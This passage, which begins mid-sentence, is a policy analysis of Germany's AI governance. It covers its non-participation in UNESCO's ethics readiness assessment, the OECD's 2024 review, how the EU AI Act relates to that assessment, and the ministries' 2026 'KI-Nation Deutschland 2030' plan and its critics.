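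RAMs in other countries have produced kinds of criticism that Germany's report lacks. In Chile, according to UNESCO, the assessment showed that ministries coordinated poorly on data and that the country had no policy on AI and the environment. Chile has since set up a national cybersecurity agency and relaunched its open data portal, though UNESCO is describing the success of its own tool, and Chile might have made these reforms anyway. In Senegal, the assessment found that farming tools trained on data from French-speaking cities did not work properly in rural areas or in local languages. Germany reported a similar shortage of data for Sorbian and Frisian but did not describe how this harms speakers of those languages.

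A RAM has an outside author, whereas Germany's report had unnamed experts and an editor whose main task was coordination. The two processes are not entirely different, since a RAM also depends on the goodwill of ministries.

Organisations outside the government have also examined Germany. The OECD carried out a survey and interviews in all EU member states in 2024 and summarised the German results in *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. The ifo Institute was much more critical than the government in *Deutschland schlecht auf KI-Boom vorbereitet* (2026). Its researcher Oliver Falck said that Germany's high-tech sector was too small, its administration not digital enough and its education system too slow to adapt to AI. The institute did this work for the Munich chamber of industry and commerce and focused on economic growth, so although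 the work covers some of the same topics as the RAM, it is no substitute for an assessment of ethics.

### Developments since February 2025

Germany's answers are hard to compare with those of other governments. Web searches up to 6 December 2026 found neither a UNESCO summary of the first reporting round on AI ethics nor the number of states that took part. UNESCO's first summary of reports on a separate recommendation, on open science and also from November 2021, drew on 77 countries, according to カレントアウェアネス's *ユネスコ、「オープンサイエンスに関する勧告」を受けた、加盟国の取組状況をまとめた初の統合報告書を公開* (2025). That figure does not show how many states took part in the AI round.

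Web and news searches on 6 December 2026 also found no sign that Germany had begun a RAM since its refusal. UNESCO and the German government have not confirmed this, but a RAM normally starts with a public launch, so one would be hard to miss.

The German Commission also continues to work on AI through its committee on communication and information, which met in Hamburg on 19 November 2026 at the institute where Kettemann had led a research programme. According to the Hans-Bredow-Institut's *UNESCO-Fachausschuss „Kommunikation und Information“ am HBI* (2026), the members discussed media freedom and how media law should treat AI systems that provide information.

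The federal ministries have again set their own targets. In November 2026 they presented "KI-Nation Deutschland 2030", a document of goals, indicators and measures they had agreed among themselves. In the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Mehr Bericht als echte Strategie* (2026), Jasmin Ehbauer and Joris Leander Kanowski called it more of a report than a real strategy and described the ministries as talking to themselves.

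## Germany's AI strategy and the EU AI Act, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 Germany became one of the first countries to adopt a national AI strategy. The government wanted to keep the economy competitive, ensure that AI serves the common good, and embed AI in society through public debate and law. Much of this resembles the Recommendation, which UNESCO's members adopted three years later.

The federal ministries for research, economic affairs and labour ran the strategy together. The government published an interim report in November 2019 and, in December 2020, an update with more emphasis on the pandemic, the environment and international cooperation. The government first promised €3 billion and later announced an increase to €5 billion. It allocated €3.5 billion for 2019 to 2025, which suggests that it never provided most of the increase.

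In 2023 and 2024 the three ministries evaluated the strategy and invited the OECD to compare Germany with other countries. The OECD's comparison is the broadest outside assessment of German AI policy so far.

### The OECD review of 2024

The OECD published its *Artificial Intelligence Review of Germany* in June 2024. The review draws on international data and more than 90 interviews with people who work on AI in Germany. Its chapters follow the fields of the German strategy: people and skills, research, the transfer of research into business, work, regulation, and society. The OECD added a chapter on infrastructure, along with shorter studies of the public sector, health care and the environment.

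The OECD found German research excellent in all the main branches of AI. It also counted computing power as a major advantage, because Germany has many supercomputers that can train AI models, while most other European countries have too little capacity. But it had not established how many researchers and companies could use these machines. The OECD also praised the government for consulting workers about AI in the workplace, which it linked to their generally positive attitude towards AI.

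German companies were slower to use AI than those in the leading European countries, and manufacturing, on which the economy depends, was slower than other sectors. The OECD blamed a shortage of venture capital, a lack of skilled staff and a reluctance to take risks after a decade of growth. Employers complained that they could not find AI specialists, but nobody knew how large the shortage was because national studies of skills did not examine AI separately. Men still held most AI jobs, especially the senior ones.

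The findings on government are the closest to what a RAM would produce. Each federal ministry had its own rules for using AI, nobody coordinated them, and it was unclear who was responsible for oversight. The Länder lacked expertise because most of it was in the federal ministries. Most government data remained closed. The government mainly consulted employers and trade unions, while environmental groups, minorities and other parts of civil society had little say.

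The OECD recommended that the Chancellery, the head of government's office, coordinate policy on AI, data and digital infrastructure. It also recommended a thorough survey of AI skills, followed by changes to vocational training. It called for a duty to publish non-sensitive government data, better access to capital for start-ups, and a share of public computing power for smaller companies.

Three ministries asked the OECD to review their own strategy, so the review is less distant from the government than an outside assessment might be. A summary on the OECD's AI policy website refers to "our policies and research initiatives", which probably means someone on the German side helped write it. Still, the OECD criticised the coordination between ministries quite sharply, which the government did not do in its own report to UNESCO a few months later.

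### What the OECD covered and what it left thin

The OECD produced the review without UNESCO's involvement. The review covers most of the subjects in the RAM's scientific, economic and technical dimensions, often in more depth than the questionnaire requires. It also fills some of the gaps in Kettemann's study, including education, health and the labour market.

The OECD review covers legal and cultural questions in less depth. It has no chapter on culture or on languages such as Sorbian and Frisian. Where the OECD and UNESCO methods cover the same subject, they often assess different aspects of it. The OECD lists strict adherence to data protection law as one reason why researchers struggle to use health data, whereas a RAM team would examine the same law as a protection for individuals. The OECD also wants Germany to revise its public procurement guidelines so that authorities can buy more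 easily from start-ups, while UNESCO asks whether anyone checks the ethics of a product before an authority buys it.

These differences follow from the purpose of the review. The ministries wanted to know how Germany was performing in international competition, and the OECD assessed that. It noted that Germany had not yet had a large scandal over a biased AI system and warned that one could turn the public against the technology, but it did not try to find out whether German authorities were already using a biased system.

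### How the AI Act relates to a RAM

The AI Act regulates the companies and authorities that provide or use AI systems, while a RAM examines a state's laws, institutions and capacities. The two overlap because the Act is part of German law, and the government relied on it for several answers in the 2025 state report.

Germany could cite the EU AI Act when UNESCO asked about binding rules on AI, which is a good answer because few countries outside the EU have anything as detailed. Its short answer on procurement is also mainly about the Act, although a duty to buy lawful systems gives officials no guidance on choosing good ones.

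When UNESCO asked what the government does to tell people about AI, Germany cited two provisions of the EU AI Act. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and requires labels on deepfakes. Under Article 26(11), anyone who uses a high-risk system to make or support decisions about people, in fields such as employment, education and public benefits, must inform them. Neither provision applied yet when Germany submitted its report in February 2025.

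Article 26(11) also has limits. It would require a job centre that uses AI to assess a benefits claim to tell the claimant so. But the Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, exclude software that tax offices use for ordinary administrative proceedings from the high-risk category for law enforcement. A taxpayer whom such software selects for an audit may therefore never learn that it was used. A RAM team could ask the tax authorities whether they tell taxpayers about it.

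In its answer on remedies, the state report described the EU's AI Liability Directive as still under negotiation. The directive would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI system had harmed them. In the same month, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, and it later did. The AI Act lets people complain to a supervisory authority and gives them a right to an explanation of some decisions, but it does not provide compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software. It deals with injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help someone whom an algorithm had wrongly refused a benefit.

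Germany also cited the Act in relation to the environment, although the Act's environmental provisions are weak. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how much energy their models consume. Otherwise it relies mostly on technical standards and voluntary codes, and it sets no limits on data centres' use of water or land.

### The Act's timetable in Germany

Germany missed the deadline of 2 August 2025 for member states to name their supervisory authorities under the Act. In February 2026, the federal cabinet approved a bill to name them. The main authority under the bill is the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which already regulates telecommunications and energy networks.

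The EU has meanwhile delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed on new dates in May 2026. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive fields such as recruitment and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys. The negotiators left machinery to the EU's Machinery Regulation, so the Act will not apply to it directly.

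The delay applies to Article 26(11), one of the two provisions Germany cited to show that people learn about automated decisions, so that provision will not bind anyone until almost three years after the state report. The delay also applies to Article 27, the part of the Act most like UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, which requires public authorities to assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before they use it.

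### Does the Act make a RAM redundant?

The EU AI Act arguably makes a RAM assessment of Germany less necessary. Much of the RAM's legal dimension covers whether a country has rules on AI, and all 27 EU members now have the same ones. A German team would spend weeks describing a regulation that UNESCO can already read. The Act is also newer than the RAM questionnaire and covers general-purpose models, which none of the RAM's indicators cover. The ministries that would have to supply the data are now busy applying the Act.

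The Dutch RAM partly supports this, since its published summary mostly praises existing policy. A German team might have worked for a year and reached an equally mild conclusion.

The Act does not measure capacity. It requires Germany to have a supervisory authority, and a RAM would also assess whether that authority has enough trained staff. The Act requires companies and authorities to ensure that employees who work with AI understand it, but does not cover what pupils in Saxony or Bremen learn. It also barely covers many subjects in the Recommendation, including culture, minority languages and the share of women in AI jobs.

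Even in the field it covers, the Act only establishes what should happen. The OECD found in 2024 that ministries were each making their own rules for using AI. The Act forbids some uses and regulates others, but a ministry could comply fully without knowing what other ministries are doing. The postponement strengthens this argument, because some of the most important rules will not apply in Germany for another year.

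The EU AI Act makes perhaps part of one of the methodology's five dimensions unnecessary. Germany could reasonably have asked UNESCO for a shorter assessment focused on public authorities and the Länder on that basis, but the Act is a poor reason to decline the method altogether. Germany has never publicly given it as the reason.

### "KI-Nation Deutschland 2030"

The government presented a new plan, "KI-Nation Deutschland 2030" (AI Nation Germany 2030), at its Digital Summit in Berlin on 2 and 3 November 2026. The coalition agreement had declared Germany an "AI nation" without defining the term, and the ministries now had to agree on what it meant.

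A task force led by Markus Richter, state secretary at the digital ministry, began work on 2 July. *Bundesregierung gründet KI-Taskforce* (2026) reports that the Chancellery set it up and that its first job was to take stock of what the government was already doing. Grams IT's *KI-Nation 2030* (2026), a blog post based on the full 39-page plan, attributes the order to the National Security Council. Both may be right, since the chancellor chairs that council. Either way, the centre of government was involved, as the OECD had recommended, although a ministry led the work.

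The plan has 18 main measures in six areas: society, security, use, infrastructure, talent, and "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. According to Grams IT, the targets for 2030 include these:

- At least 80% of large companies and 55% of small and medium-sized ones use AI.
- AI accounts for at least 10% of economic output.
- At least 90% of federal authorities use one or more AI applications in their regular work.
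- At least 80% of the population use AI in everyday life.
- The capacity of AI data centres is four times what it was in 2025.
- Germany has a stake in at least three European laboratories that develop frontier models.

To measure progress towards the target for federal authorities, the government will have to count how many use AI, which is useful because it left that figure out of its report to UNESCO. But an authority with one translation tool will count the same as one that uses AI to decide thousands of cases. All six targets measure how much AI Germany has or uses, not whether people can challenge a decision, and none refers to the Recommendation.

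The plan openly acknowledges how far behind Germany is. Private investors put about $286 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, about 73 times the $3.9 billion they invested in Germany. Yet the government included no new money in the plan. According to page 10, the targets and measures do not commit anyone to funding or bind the Länder or local authorities, although the plan depends on their help.

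### The critics

The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a digital rights campaign group, objected first to how the government wrote the plan, because only ministries sat on the task force. The group also said that many of the measures came from earlier coalition agreements and digital strategies and had been relabelled as AI policy. The planned AI safety institute, for instance, was not new, and the group feared that it might consist only of a name and a few existing posts at the federal cybersecurity office.

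The plan's target of 10% of economic output was not new either, as the research ministry had already published it in a leaflet in May 2026 (BMFTR 2026). The roadmap it belongs to, part of the Hightech Agenda Deutschland, also includes a target of four times as many AI start-ups as in 2025 and lists the ministries that are to help. Reusing the target makes the plan less of a new start than it appeared at the summit, though reuse isn't a fault in itself and may show that the ministries are coordinating better than they did in 2024.

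The group was most puzzled that the ministries' plan hardly deals with EU law, including the AI Act. This is a serious gap, because Germany had used the Act to answer many questions about ethics and rights in its state report 21 months before the plan. The group also noted that the plan presents society as its framework but barely addresses it in the measures, most of which are industrial policy.

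Journalists made similar complaints about the summit. Menhard (2026) reported in *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission* that civil society groups were either not invited or relegated to side events. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, divided the debate into a "Team Yes" and a "Team No" and placed people who raise the risks of AI in the second. Leisegang (2026) argued in *Im Takt der Wirtschaft* that the government had missed a chance to discuss how society should regulate AI. Both pieces are opinionated, but they fit what the OECD had found two years earlier about who gets to take part in policy discussions.

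The ifo Institut addressed the economic side of the subject on the day the summit opened. Information and communications technology (ICT) produces only 4.6% of Germany's value added, placing it in the lower middle of the EU. In 2025 Germany imported $11 billion more in ICT services than it exported. If ifo is right that public administration and schools are also adapting too slowly, the government will struggle to reach even its economic targets without the Länder, which the plan does not bind.

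### The RAM's ten questions, applied to the plan

A RAM team asks any country with a national AI strategy ten follow-up questions. Neither UNESCO nor the German government has applied them to "KI-Nation Deutschland 2030". The answers below are an unofficial illustration based on published accounts of the plan, whereas a RAM team would also interview the ministries.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
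|---|---|---|
| Has anyone assessed whether it works? | Not yet | The government published it in November 2026. |
| Does it deal with ethics? | Partly | It calls for safe AI under human control, but the known targets measure use and capacity. |
| Did a diverse team write it? | Doubtful | The task force consisted only of ministries. |
| Was there a consultation? | No sign of one | Six working groups inside the government prepared it. |
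| Does it protect human rights? | Unclear | The AI Act, which contains many of the relevant safeguards, hardly features. |
| Is there a plan for carrying it out? | Partly | There are 18 measures, but they do not bind the Länder. |
| Is one body in charge? | Yes | The task force continues under the digital ministry's state secretary. |
| Does it have a budget? | No | It expressly leaves funding decisions open. |
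| Does it provide for impact assessments? | Unclear | Article 27 of the AI Act will require some from December 2027 in any case. |
| Will anyone monitor progress? | Yes | There are 46 indicators, and the task force will meet at least every three months. |

The answer to UNESCO's question on monitoring is more generous to Germany than it looks, partly because the question does not cover who does the monitoring. Hesse (2026), in *Deutschland will zur KI-Nation werden*, reports that the government plans to review progress and adjust the measures where necessary. But the state secretaries who meet each quarter will be reviewing their own ministries, and some of the 46 indicators have no target to measure against.

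Other answers depend on what counts as a strategy. A ministry could object that the 2026 plan is only a report on agreed goals, and that the 2018 strategy remains Germany's real one. The 2018 strategy would score better than the newer plan on several RAM questions, including those about funding and consultation. It had a budget from the start, and the ministries evaluated it and invited the OECD to help. The government also consulted people outside the administration while writing it, though employers and unions dominated.
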